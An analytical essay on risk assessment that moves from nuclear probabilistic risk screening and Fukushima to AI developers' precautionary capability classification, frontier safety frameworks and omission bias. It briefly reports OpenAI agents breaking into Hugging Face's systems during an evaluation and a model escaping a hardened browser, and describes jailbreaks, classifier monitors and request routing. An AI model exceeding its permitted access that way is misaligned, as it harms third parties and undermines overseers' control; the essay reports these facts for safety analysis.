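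A realistic but limited analysis uses best estimates and goes only as far as necessary. The analyst first asks whether the initiating event is rare enough to leave out. If it isn't, the analyst examines the accident sequences that follow from it and may eventually have to model some of them in full.

Analysts can start with an upper bound on the risk and make their assumptions less pessimistic only if the result is too high. Each such change requires more evidence. For a bound, analysts only have to be confident that the true risk is lower, whereas a realistic estimate has to be roughly right.

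A bound has no stated level of confidence. It might correspond to the 95th or 98th percentile of a full analysis, but Drouin and colleagues point out that finding the percentile would require doing the full analysis, which the bound is meant to replace.

### Numerical criteria and their conditions

To decide whether an estimate is small enough, analysts compare it with a screening criterion. Drouin and colleagues give these examples, among others:

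| What the analyst wants to leave out | Numerical limit | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating event | Below 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year and below 10% of the core damage frequency (CDF) from internal events | Core damage would also require at least two sets of safety equipment to fail independently of the event |
| Initiating event | Below 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year and below 1% of the CDF from internal events | The event does not damage the core directly, or breach or bypass the containment |
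| Initiating event | Below 10⁻⁸ per year | None |
| Fire compartment | CDF below 10⁻⁷ and large early releases below 10⁻⁸ per year | All omitted compartments together contribute less than 5% of the fire CDF |
| External hazard | CDF from the design-basis event below 10⁻⁶ per year, on a conservative analysis | Smaller, more frequent events of the same kind are also negligible |

The conditions matter as much as the frequency limits. An event expected once in two million years is rare enough to leave out if two separate sets of equipment would also have to fail before the core was damaged. A burst reactor vessel with the same frequency must stay in the evaluation because it could damage the core directly.

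Under the condition on external hazards, a plant owner can't leave out floods altogether just by showing that the largest flood the plant was designed for is too rare to matter. The owner also has to check the 100-year flood, which is smaller but happens much more often and could cause more core damage over time.

Fixed limits can be too loose for newer reactors. GE Hitachi's goal for the BWRX-300's CDF is 10⁻⁶ per year, so an external hazard just below the limit in the last row could nearly double the CDF. Drouin and colleagues therefore say that screening criteria should account for the lower CDFs of advanced reactors.

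Analysts can also underestimate the probability of a sequence by treating human errors as independent. Three errors with a probability of 0.01 each would then have a combined probability of 10⁻⁶, but a single cause, such as an operator falling ill, could produce all three. Drouin and colleagues suggest a minimum of 10⁻⁵ for the combined probability, ten times that figure. Analysts who want to screen out a sequence using a lower value have to study the dependence between the errors in detail.

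### Why the cumulative limit takes precedence

Many small omissions can add up to a large one, so Drouin and colleagues set two limits for accident sequences. Each omitted sequence should contribute less than 1 percent of the final CDF for its hazard, and all omitted sequences together less than 5 percent.

Suppose the CDF from internal floods is 10⁻⁵ per year and one sequence accounts for 8 × 10⁻⁷, or 8 percent, which is too large to leave out. But an analyst could divide it into ten sequences according to which of ten valves fails first. Each would contribute 0.8 percent and pass the individual test, although the plant's risk would be the same. Together they would still contribute 8 percent and fail the cumulative test.

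The cumulative limit takes precedence because its result doesn't depend on how finely the analyst divides the accidents. If the omitted total exceeds 5 percent, the analyst has to lower the individual limit. With a limit of 0.5 percent, for example, all ten sequences would go back into the model.

Five percent of a hazard's risk can still be substantial. Fires contributed 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ to the core damage frequency of the plant that Sancaktar and colleagues modelled, and 5 percent of that is about 3 × 10⁻⁶. Omitting this amount might be tolerable when estimating the plant's total risk. But if a proposed change doubled the frequency of the omitted accidents, leaving them out would hide an increase about three times the NRC's 10⁻⁶ limit for the smallest class of risk increases.

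Analysts have to recheck earlier screening for every new decision. For example, they may have left out tornadoes because barriers protect the equipment from flying debris. That reason no longer holds if the owner plans to move a barrier during maintenance.

### A worked example with fire missing

Suppose a plant change adds 4 × 10⁻⁷ per year to the CDF from the hazards in the PRA, which has no fire model. Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, the NRC normally considers increases below 10⁻⁶ per year without asking for the plant's total CDF. The change can therefore add almost 6 × 10⁻⁷ per year from fires before the total increase reaches that limit.

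The only fires that could make a difference to the change are in one area of the plant, where they occur at a rate of 2 × 10⁻³ per year, or once in 500 years. The owner assumes that each fire destroys everything in the area. To find the effect of the change, the owner can set all that equipment to "failed" in the existing PRA and calculate the chance of core damage with and without the change. Multiplying the difference by the fire frequency gives the added fire risk:

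| Chance of core damage the change adds, given a fire | Increase from fires, per year | Total increase, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 × 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ |

In the first row, the total stays below 10⁻⁶ even though the owner has assumed the worst about every fire, so a detailed fire model could not raise it above that level. The second row is the break-even point.

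In the third row, the bound of 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ is too high to show that the increase is below 10⁻⁶. The true increase may be far below that threshold, because most fires don't destroy a whole area, but the owner hasn't shown this. To justify an increase of 2.4 × 10⁻⁶, the owner would also have to show that the plant's total CDF is below 10⁻⁴, which is difficult without a fire model.

The owner could look for evidence that most of the fires are harmless. If only one in five could spread far enough to damage important equipment, the increase from fires would fall to 4 × 10⁻⁷ and the total to 8 × 10⁻⁷. The request would then depend on that one-in-five figure, and NRC staff would want to know where it came from. Without that evidence, the owner has to narrow the change or build a fire model, since the American PRA standard covers fire. For a hazard with no endorsed standard, the owner could submit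 the crude estimate and let the staff weigh it.

The calculation also has to include every affected area. If the change affected ten areas like the one in the first row, fires would add 2 × 10⁻⁶ in total, and the request would exceed the limit again.

### How a bound can go wrong

The most destructive event doesn't always give the largest increase in risk. Suppose a change raises a pump's failure probability from 0.01 to 0.02, and the pump and its only backup are in the same area. A fire that destroys both leads to core damage with or without the change, so the calculated increase is zero. After a smaller fire that destroys only the backup, the plant depends on the pump, so the change adds 0.01 to the probability of core damage. If such fires occur at a rate of 10⁻³ per year, the change increases the core damage frequency by 10⁻⁵ per year. To bound the increase in risk, the owner has to find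 the fires for which the change matters most.

A bound also fails if the analyst considers too narrow a range of events. Drouin and colleagues imagine a PRA that omits pipe breaks, whose owner tries to fill the gap with a study of breaks between 8 and 24 inches across. The worst break in that range is not a bound, because a smaller or larger one could be worse. A small break can be dangerous because the reactor stays at high pressure, which stops low-pressure pumps from injecting water. The frequency also has to cover the full range, so the analyst has to multiply the outcome of the worst break by the combined frequency of all the breaks missing from the PRA.

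Even a full range of sizes may miss the worst case if size is the wrong measure. Bensi, Mohammadi and colleagues (2022) note in *Uncertainty in External Hazard Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* that analysts usually describe a flood by the height of the water. But debris, waves or erosion may break a barrier that is high enough to keep still water out, and a barrier that holds for an hour may fail after a day. Analysts also tend to model earthquakes, winds and floods separately, so they may miss the combined effects of two hazards.

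Pessimistic estimates can also hide what matters most at a plant. In one PRA that Sparre and Authén describe, analysts used the same model of a pump's power supply for several safety functions. Batteries might have run down by the time some of those functions were needed, so the analysts assumed that batteries could never help start the standby pumps. This assumption barely affected the plant's CDF, but it gave unrealistic results about which power sources were most important.

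In another of Sparre and Authén's examples, extreme snow might collapse a roof and damage one or two of a plant's four emergency diesel generators. Engineers had calculated whether the roof could carry the load, but turning that result into a probability of collapse involved a lot of guesswork. The plant's calculated risk then depended on which sets of equipment were running, so staff who followed it from day to day could see it change when they switched equipment, even though the change might come mainly from the uncertain snow estimate.

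Drouin and colleagues conclude that conservative estimates are useful mainly for showing that a missing risk is small, and much less useful for ranking equipment.

### Compensatory measures

If a result is above the guideline or too close to it, the owner can offer compensatory measures, some of which analysts can put into the PRA. For example, operators might lower the reactor's pressure by hand in place of an automatic system. The analyst includes the probability that they fail and recalculates the CDF to see how much the measure helps.

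Other measures are harder to model. If a fire barrier is faulty, the owner may post a fire watch, a worker who looks for fires and raises the alarm. This helps with slow fires, such as smouldering cables, but is useless against a high-energy arcing fault, an electrical short circuit that destroys equipment almost at once. The owner therefore has to know which kinds of fire make up the risk.

In the third row of the fire example, fires added 2 × 10⁻⁶ per year. If half of that risk came from arcing faults, even a perfect fire watch could remove only the other half. The total increase would fall from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ and still be too high. An owner who assumed that a fire watch prevents most fires would wrongly conclude that it had solved the problem.

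Owners may need several of these remedies for one request. Drouin and colleagues describe a hypothetical owner who wants to extend the permitted repair time for a cooling system from three days to seven. The owner screens out some missing hazards and makes conservative estimates for others, but the first results could exceed the guidelines. The owner then makes the fire model less pessimistic and adds compensatory measures, which brings the results within the guidelines. Drouin and colleagues caution that owners shouldn't use such measures to avoid developing a proper PRA model.

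### Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut off grid power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The emergency diesel generators started as designed, but less than an hour later a tsunami flooded the site and disabled all but one of them. Three reactors overheated, and their cores melted.

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the plant, had estimated the tsunami hazard several times. It gave these heights, measured from a local port's reference level, in its *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* of December 2011:

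| Estimate or measurement | Height in metres |
|---|---|
| Original design, from the tsunami after Chile's 1960 earthquake | 3.1 |
| Estimate using a 2002 method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | 5.4–6.1 |
| Ground level at Units 1 to 4 | 10 |
| Flood around Units 1 to 4 in 2011 | 11.5–15.5 |

The ground at Fukushima Daiichi was originally 30 to 35 metres high. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, TEPCO lowered it mainly to make seawater cooling cheaper, and assumed from recent historical records that floods would not be a danger.

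A short record may not include the largest possible wave, so the largest wave on record is not an upper bound. The IAEA says that engineers in the 1960s and 1970s commonly allowed for this when estimating earthquakes and the tsunamis they cause, by assuming an earthquake stronger than any on record at the closest point to the site. TEPCO originally assumed a tsunami only as high as the highest on record.

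Like the study of pipe breaks, the second estimate considered too narrow a range of events. In 2002 a government research body said that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could occur anywhere along a stretch of ocean trench that included the waters off Fukushima. TEPCO's estimate of 5.4 to 6.1 metres left out tsunamis from the trench off Fukushima because the civil engineers' method did not include them.

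In 2008 TEPCO made trial calculations that included such an earthquake, and later others based on a model of the Jogan tsunami of 869. The IAEA writes that analyses made before the accident had turned Fukushima Daiichi from a "dry site" into a "wet site", which it defines as a site where the flood level is above the ground on which the main buildings stand.

TEPCO called the 2008 calculations hypothetical because experts had not agreed on how to model an earthquake off Fukushima. In June 2009 it asked the civil engineers' society to work out a model. It also searched the coast for deposits from the Jogan tsunami, found them only in the north of the prefecture, and decided it needed more research. The review was still going on when the 2011 tsunami struck.

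TEPCO had some grounds for doubt, because a government disaster council had not adopted the 2002 opinion for the waters off Fukushima. The 2011 earthquake also differed from both trial models. A magnitude 9.0 earthquake releases about 16 times as much energy as one of 8.2, so a sea wall built to the trial height might not have kept all the water out.

But these doubts don't explain why TEPCO kept relying on the lower estimate in the meantime. Under the NRC's procedure, an owner who wants to leave out a hazard has to show that it is negligible. TEPCO instead treated the higher flood level as unproven and waited for experts to confirm it. The IAEA criticised the lack of interim measures. Without knowing the exact wave height, TEPCO could have installed watertight doors to protect some electrical equipment and stored spare batteries on higher ground. During the accident, flooding disabled almost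 all the switchgear needed to connect outside power, and workers used car batteries to operate valves.

Japanese regulators had asked plant owners to recheck earthquake hazards from 2006, but they gave tsunamis less priority and did not require TEPCO to reassess the tsunami hazard fully. NAIIC, a commission appointed by Japan's parliament, found that both TEPCO and the safety agency had known since at least 2006 that a major tsunami could cut off all power at the plant, and had put off safety measures, according to the Star Tribune's *Key findings* (2012). Its chairman called the accident a "profoundly manmade disaster" that people could and should have foreseen. Okuyama (2026) writes in *TEPCO and its governance* that the later criminal investigation and trials revealed that TEPCO's management had deferred tsunami protection. He argues that companies should not ignore their engineers' technical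 judgement without a valid reason when lives are at stake.

A separate government committee under the engineer Yotaro Hatamura also blamed TEPCO and the regulators for failing to plan for a massive natural disaster. It called for measures against any massive accident or disaster "regardless of event probability" (Common Dreams, 2012). Taken literally, this would rule out screening by frequency and require owners to protect their plants even against meteorites. A more practical reading is that owners should prepare for severe consequences, such as losing all power, without first agreeing on how likely each cause is.

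## Assuming the danger when an AI evaluation cannot rule it out

AI developers often cannot tell from their capability evaluations whether a new model could do something dangerous. A nuclear plant owner with a gap in a probabilistic risk assessment can sometimes calculate the most risk the gap could add, but an AI developer rarely has the failure rates to do this. Anthropic and OpenAI have sometimes used precautionary classification instead, which means assuming that a model has the dangerous capability and applying the safeguards it would then need.

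### How the rule works

The developer defines a dangerous capability in advance, decides what safeguards it would require, and then tests for it. The rule changes the outcome only when the tests are inconclusive:

| What the evaluations show | Waiting for proof of danger | Precautionary classification |
|---|---|---|
| Capability clearly absent | Ordinary safeguards | Ordinary safeguards |
| Unclear | Ordinary safeguards | Stricter safeguards |
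| Capability clearly present | Stricter safeguards | Stricter safeguards |

Anthropic included this rule in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The version in force in 2025 required stricter safeguards if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. Anyone who wanted to keep the ordinary safeguards therefore had to justify doing so, just as a plant owner who wants to leave a hazard out of a risk assessment has to show that it is negligible.

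Precautionary classification resembles a bounding analysis but is less complete. In the event tree for misuse, it in effect assigns a probability of 1 to the model's help being useful, much as the plant owner in the fire example assumed the worst about every fire. But the plant owner also knew how often fires occur and had a limit to compare the result with. The AI developer does not know how often attacks are attempted and usually has no numerical limit.

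Suppose *r* is the yearly risk from a model that has the capability and only ordinary safeguards. If stricter safeguards stop nine attacks in ten, the remaining risk is at most 0.1*r*, whether or not the model has the capability. But without an estimate of *r*, nobody knows whether 0.1*r* is acceptable.

The rule can still make sense without that estimate, because leaving out necessary safeguards could contribute to a catastrophe, which is much worse than spending money and blocking some legitimate requests unnecessarily. If the expected harm from releasing a capable model without the safeguards is 1,000 times the harm from adding them, and they would prevent half of it, they are worth having whenever the chance that the model is capable exceeds 1 in 500, and few evaluations could show that the chance is lower.

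### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 without knowing whether it needed stricter safeguards. A model would need them if it could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below this threshold not to need them. Opus 4 did clearly better on some tasks that stand in for weapons work, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic had not yet determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and explained that such judgements take longer as models approach it.

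Anthropic therefore applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for the first time. Separate language models, called classifiers, check what users ask and what Opus 4 answers, and block certain harmful information. They are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably get past a model's safeguards. Experts had advised Anthropic that AI would mostly add to the danger by helping repeatedly over a long period, so blocking single facts mattered less. Anthropic also used slower programs to look for jailbreaks afterwards and paid outside researchers to report them. It exempted some vetted users from the blocks. To make the model harder to steal, Anthropic limited how fast data could leave the computers that held it.

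These safeguards did not cover every danger Anthropic was assuming. The threshold included four kinds of weapon, but the classifiers at first dealt only with biological ones. Testers had also found a few jailbreaks that might work, though Anthropic said it knew how to fix them. The company kept the option of returning to its ordinary protections if further tests showed Opus 4 was below the threshold.

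### ChatGPT agent

In July 2025 OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code, as "High" in biology and chemistry. Under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, this rating is for systems that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the company had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this.

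The test results were mixed. ChatGPT agent scored no higher than earlier models on virology troubleshooting. On ten questions that required a thorough search of the scientific literature, it answered four correctly, while OpenAI's o3 model averaged 1.5. Seven biosafety and biosecurity experts thought it could help graduate students considerably, but it also made mistakes that could set someone with some experience back by months. OpenAI reasoned that its previous models were already close to the threshold, and that several small improvements could take a model across it even if none looked important alone.

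OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added two automated monitors. The first picked out conversations about biology, and the second judged whether the content was dangerous. The second monitor caught 84 percent of the dangerous content in a deliberately difficult set of examples. OpenAI also banned users who sought help with biological weapons. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven universal jailbreaks that worked on early versions. OpenAI fixed all seven but accepted that people might discover others after release.

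OpenAI also quizzed people trained in sciences other than biology on how to produce two biological agents. With ChatGPT agent, the average score rose from 44.7 to 50.5 percent for one agent and fell from 37.8 to 36.9 percent for the other. OpenAI took this as evidence that novices gained little, but it had designed the study to detect only a large effect and could easily have missed a moderate one. Participants used a version with safeguards, so low scores could mean either that the model couldn't help much or that the safeguards stopped it from helping.

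### A trial with novices in a laboratory

A quiz cannot show whether someone could do the practical work. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues had 153 novices carry out tasks in a biology laboratory. Of those with AI help, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without it.

These percentages correspond to 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. With so few successes, the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from about 0.2 to 2.8. The results are therefore compatible with AI reducing a novice's chance of success by more than three-quarters or almost tripling it. Researchers would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6 percent rate.

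The trial also used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about the more capable models that developers have released since. A larger trial would take longer and might be out of date sooner. A developer that insisted on such evidence would have to hold back a model for months or release it before the results came in.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

Cybersecurity is easier to test than biology because a simulated computer network can stand in for a real one. Even so, OpenAI could not decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, had reached its "High" level in cybersecurity. A model at that level can automate either attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the search for flaws that attackers could use in practice.

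According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), past severe cyber incidents all required three skills: finding advanced ways to exploit flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. OpenAI used one benchmark for each skill. It classified a model that failed any of them as below High, but did not treat passing all three as proof that a model was High.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. Compared with GPT-5.2-Codex, it was no better at professional-level hacking puzzles, slightly better at exploiting web applications (90 percent against 87), and much better in simulated networks (80 percent of scenarios against 53). But the networks had no defenders to notice and interrupt an attack. Irregular, an outside security company, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a separate test of multi-stage attacks. On two of Irregular's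 other three groups of challenges, the earlier GPT-5.2-thinking scored higher, though Irregular ran the two models with different software.

OpenAI's reasoning also depends on good elicitation. If a model fails because the testers used it badly, they may wrongly conclude that it is below High.

In February 2026 OpenAI decided to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High. It trained the model to refuse harmful actions against other people's systems and monitored users for signs of an attack. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors sent high-risk requests to the less capable GPT-5.2. Logged-in users could still use the advanced capabilities by default, but OpenAI required those who often used the riskier ones to verify their identity. It left access this open partly because defenders use the same techniques to find and repair flaws.

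### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "Critical" capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general instruction.

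At this level, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, even for models the company does not plan to release. OpenAI introduced isolated test environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring alone used about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. The company had also paused some training for two weeks, partly because its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a separate evaluation.

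Further tests confirmed the assumption. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level. The model had scored perfectly on a benchmark of known flaws, but it might have seen them in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did well on this test, and it also discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI's precautionary classification had put stricter controls in place more than three weeks before this conclusion.

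OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. The model refused 91.5 percent of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, and other safeguards were meant to catch some of the rest. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI warned the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

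### When adequate safeguards do not exist

Precautionary classification allows a release only if the developer's safeguards are adequate for the risk level it assumes. Anthropic had started preparing its ASL-3 protections before it released Opus 4. OpenAI was less prepared for a Critical model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 framework, had already pointed out that OpenAI had not worked out how to respond to one. In August 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that it needed a broader approach than the existing framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that it was rewriting the document.

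OpenAI could pause work on Astra while it strengthened its safeguards. If nobody knew how to build adequate safeguards for some future model, the developer could follow the rule only by stopping, which a company may not be willing to do. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development. Reporting on the 2025 revision of OpenAI's framework, Fortune (2025) wrote that the company would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. A rival's release might reduce the extra harm from a second release, but it would not make either model's safeguards adequate.

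Developers also decide for themselves whether their safeguards are adequate, and outsiders have little basis for checking that judgement. Another commentary, *ChatGPT Agent*, criticised OpenAI's security standard for High models as too vague for outsiders to disprove a claim to have met it.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found similar weaknesses across the industry when it scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from fields such as nuclear power and aviation. The median score was 18 percent, with Anthropic highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. If a company promises to reduce risk "sufficiently" without defining that limit, it can decide afterwards what "sufficiently" means.

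The scores measure written commitments, so a company might do more or less in practice than its framework promises. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But they calculate that a company would score 54 percent if it matched the best of the twelve companies on each criterion, so the frameworks could improve a good deal without new science.

### The developers' case

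Anthropic and OpenAI argue that it is better to apply safeguards too early than to wait for proof. Anthropic wanted its protections ready before it needed them, and expected to improve them through use. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company had activated ChatGPT agent's safeguards without definitive evidence of the danger. Another employee thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without them. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, called the classification a significant step.

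The argument for assuming the danger is strong when a developer has tested safeguards and can tolerate some false alarms. Waiting for a decisive trial of ChatGPT agent would have either delayed its release or left users with weaker protections in the meantime. Developers can also relax the safeguards later if the danger turns out not to exist.

However, a developer that has already applied the safeguards has less reason to find out whether they are necessary. OpenAI released GPT-5 with almost the same statement about biology as it had made for ChatGPT agent, again without definitive evidence, and in February 2026 it was still "treating" its newest model as High. Leaving the question open does little harm while the safeguards work, but if somebody got around them, OpenAI would not know how much danger that created.

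### Ruling out the next level

A developer that assumes a risk level as a precaution still has to rule out the level above it. To release Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic had to determine that the model did not need the stricter ASL-4 protections. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, but concluded from other tests that it was below High in its ability to improve AI systems.

Anthropic's later assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, was more definite about the lower level. Anthropic found that the model had reached the CB-1 threshold, which concerns help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns novel ones.

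The finding about CB-2 requires stronger evidence than the one about CB-1, because a mistake about CB-2 would leave the model without protections it needed, while a mistake about CB-1 would at worst have meant unnecessary safeguards. Such evidence is hard to get. The laboratory trial could not rule out a near-tripling of novices' success, and nobody can ethically run a similar trial in which experts build a new weapon.

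### The objection from MIRI

Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, argue that developers' frameworks suggest a better understanding of the risks than anyone has. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published the essay as its authors' own view. They reviewed five frameworks dating from December 2023 to March 2025, all of which predate the four classifications described above.

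Collman and colleagues mainly object that developers look for particular dangers without estimating the total risk. An evaluation gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, yet several frameworks treat a low score as conclusive. Collman and colleagues want developers to estimate the chance that they will fail to anticipate, detect, or protect against a dangerous capability. They also want developers to estimate the risk that would remain after all their safeguards, even if the numbers are partly guesses.

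Precautionary classification answers part of this objection, because it treats a result near the threshold as a possible sign of danger. But it does not help when a test misses a capability so badly that the model appears to be far below the threshold, and it does not estimate total risk. Such an estimate can itself create false confidence. The Reactor Safety Study, for example, claimed far more precision than its data justified. That is a reason to publish wide ranges and explain what they leave out, rather than to publish no estimate.

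The rule also applies only to dangers on the developer's list. Collman and colleagues point out that Anthropic left highly persuasive AI models out of its commitments because it considered this capability "not yet sufficiently understood". Uncertainty about biological weapons was a reason to apply stricter safeguards to Opus 4, but because persuasion was not on the list, no test result for it could trigger them.

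## Allowing for risks nobody has listed

When people judge risk from a list of hazards, they tend to overlook the hazards missing from it. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested this with a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start.

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, describe how they asked college students to imagine 100 trips delayed because the engine would not start, and to estimate how many of the delays each cause accounted for. One group saw a diagram with six named causes and a seventh category, "all other problems". Two other groups saw diagrams with three of the six causes removed. The instructions warned every group that the named causes probably did not cover all possibilities. The students gave these average answers:

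| Share of delays (%) | Full diagram | Starting system, ignition and mischief removed | Battery, fuel system and engine removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| Correct share for "all other problems", given the full-diagram answers | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

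Faulty ignition still causes car failures when a diagram omits it, so the missing causes' shares should have moved to "all other problems". In the second column, that category should have grown sixfold, from 7.8 to 46.8 percent, but it less than doubled. The students mostly gave the missing shares to the causes still listed.

These answers had to add up to 100, so the missing share had to be added to other answers. But in a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), leaving out an accident lowers the total risk estimate. In a second study, which was closer to this situation, people who saw a shortened diagram judged starting failures as a whole to be less likely.

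Slovic and colleagues also tested car mechanics with about 15 years' experience, and called them almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. The mechanics' results were somewhat better than that description suggests. Those who saw a shortened diagram gave "all other problems" 21.5 percent when it should have had 44.1. They made about 41 percent of the necessary adjustment, compared with 16 percent for students who saw the same diagram, though only 29 mechanics took part. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* similarly reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully.

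Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested several explanations and found that a major one was availability, the tendency to judge causes as more common when they come to mind more easily. Reactor analysts have checklists and peer reviewers to remind them of what they have forgotten, so their errors may well be smaller. But asking them for wider ranges may not be enough. Slovic and colleagues describe seven internationally known engineers who predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50 percent chance of containing the answer, but none of the seven ranges contained it.

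### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, propose a way to include mistakes and omissions in a risk estimate. They point out that a calculated probability is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

A risk report supplies only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose a report puts this at 10⁻⁶, there is a 1 percent chance that its argument is flawed, and the risk would be 10⁻³ if it were:

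P(X) = (10⁻⁶ × 0.99) + (10⁻³ × 0.01) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

The overall risk is eleven times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw. If engineers improved the design until the report's figure fell to 10⁻⁷, the overall risk would fall by only 8 percent.

The correction matters much less when the stated risk is higher. With the same assumptions about flaws, a stated risk of 10⁻⁴ would rise by only 9 percent. An allowance for flawed arguments therefore matters much more for a new reactor with a claimed core damage frequency (CDF) of 10⁻⁶ than for an older plant with one near 10⁻⁴.

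To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues consider the theory, the model and the calculations separately. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old relied on an inadequate theory, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory but left one reaction out of their model, so they predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons when the actual yield was 15. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation error in which one piece of software used Imperial units and another used metric ones.

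Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. This rate is only a rough guide to how often risk assessments are flawed, because an assessment may receive much closer review than an ordinary paper but may also involve many more steps. One safety analysis of a particle collider in New York took about 30 steps to conclude that the risk of destroying the Earth was below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of being wrong, over a million times the stated risk.

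The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a flaw in that analysis after the collider had run for five years. It had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody could have observed its destruction. The corrected estimate was even lower, at less than 10⁻¹² per year, so a flawed argument does not always mean that the risk was higher than stated. Ord and colleagues reply that when a stated probability is extremely low, nearly every other possible value is higher.

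The hardest number to estimate is the risk if the argument is flawed. The overall risk can depend heavily on this number, and the formula provides no way to estimate it. In the example above, lowering it from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵ would reduce the overall risk from 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, barely above the report's own figure. Raising it to 0.1 would increase the overall risk to about 10⁻³.

Analysts can reduce the chance of error by finding a second argument that does not rely on the first. Physicists did this when people feared that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. They argued that such a black hole would quickly decay. If it did not, under known physics it would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced similar black holes that stopped inside the Earth, which has survived. Even if both arguments failed, the survival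 of very dense stars showed that any such black hole would grow too slowly to matter. Each argument protects against errors in the others, unless they all share the same mistake.

### NASA's allowance and the Space Shuttle

NASA's approach uses the record of earlier programmes to judge how much a probabilistic risk assessment is likely to have missed. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett recommend leaving a margin between the calculated risk and the highest acceptable risk. The margin covers unknown risks, which nobody has identified, and underappreciated risks, which people know about but underestimate.

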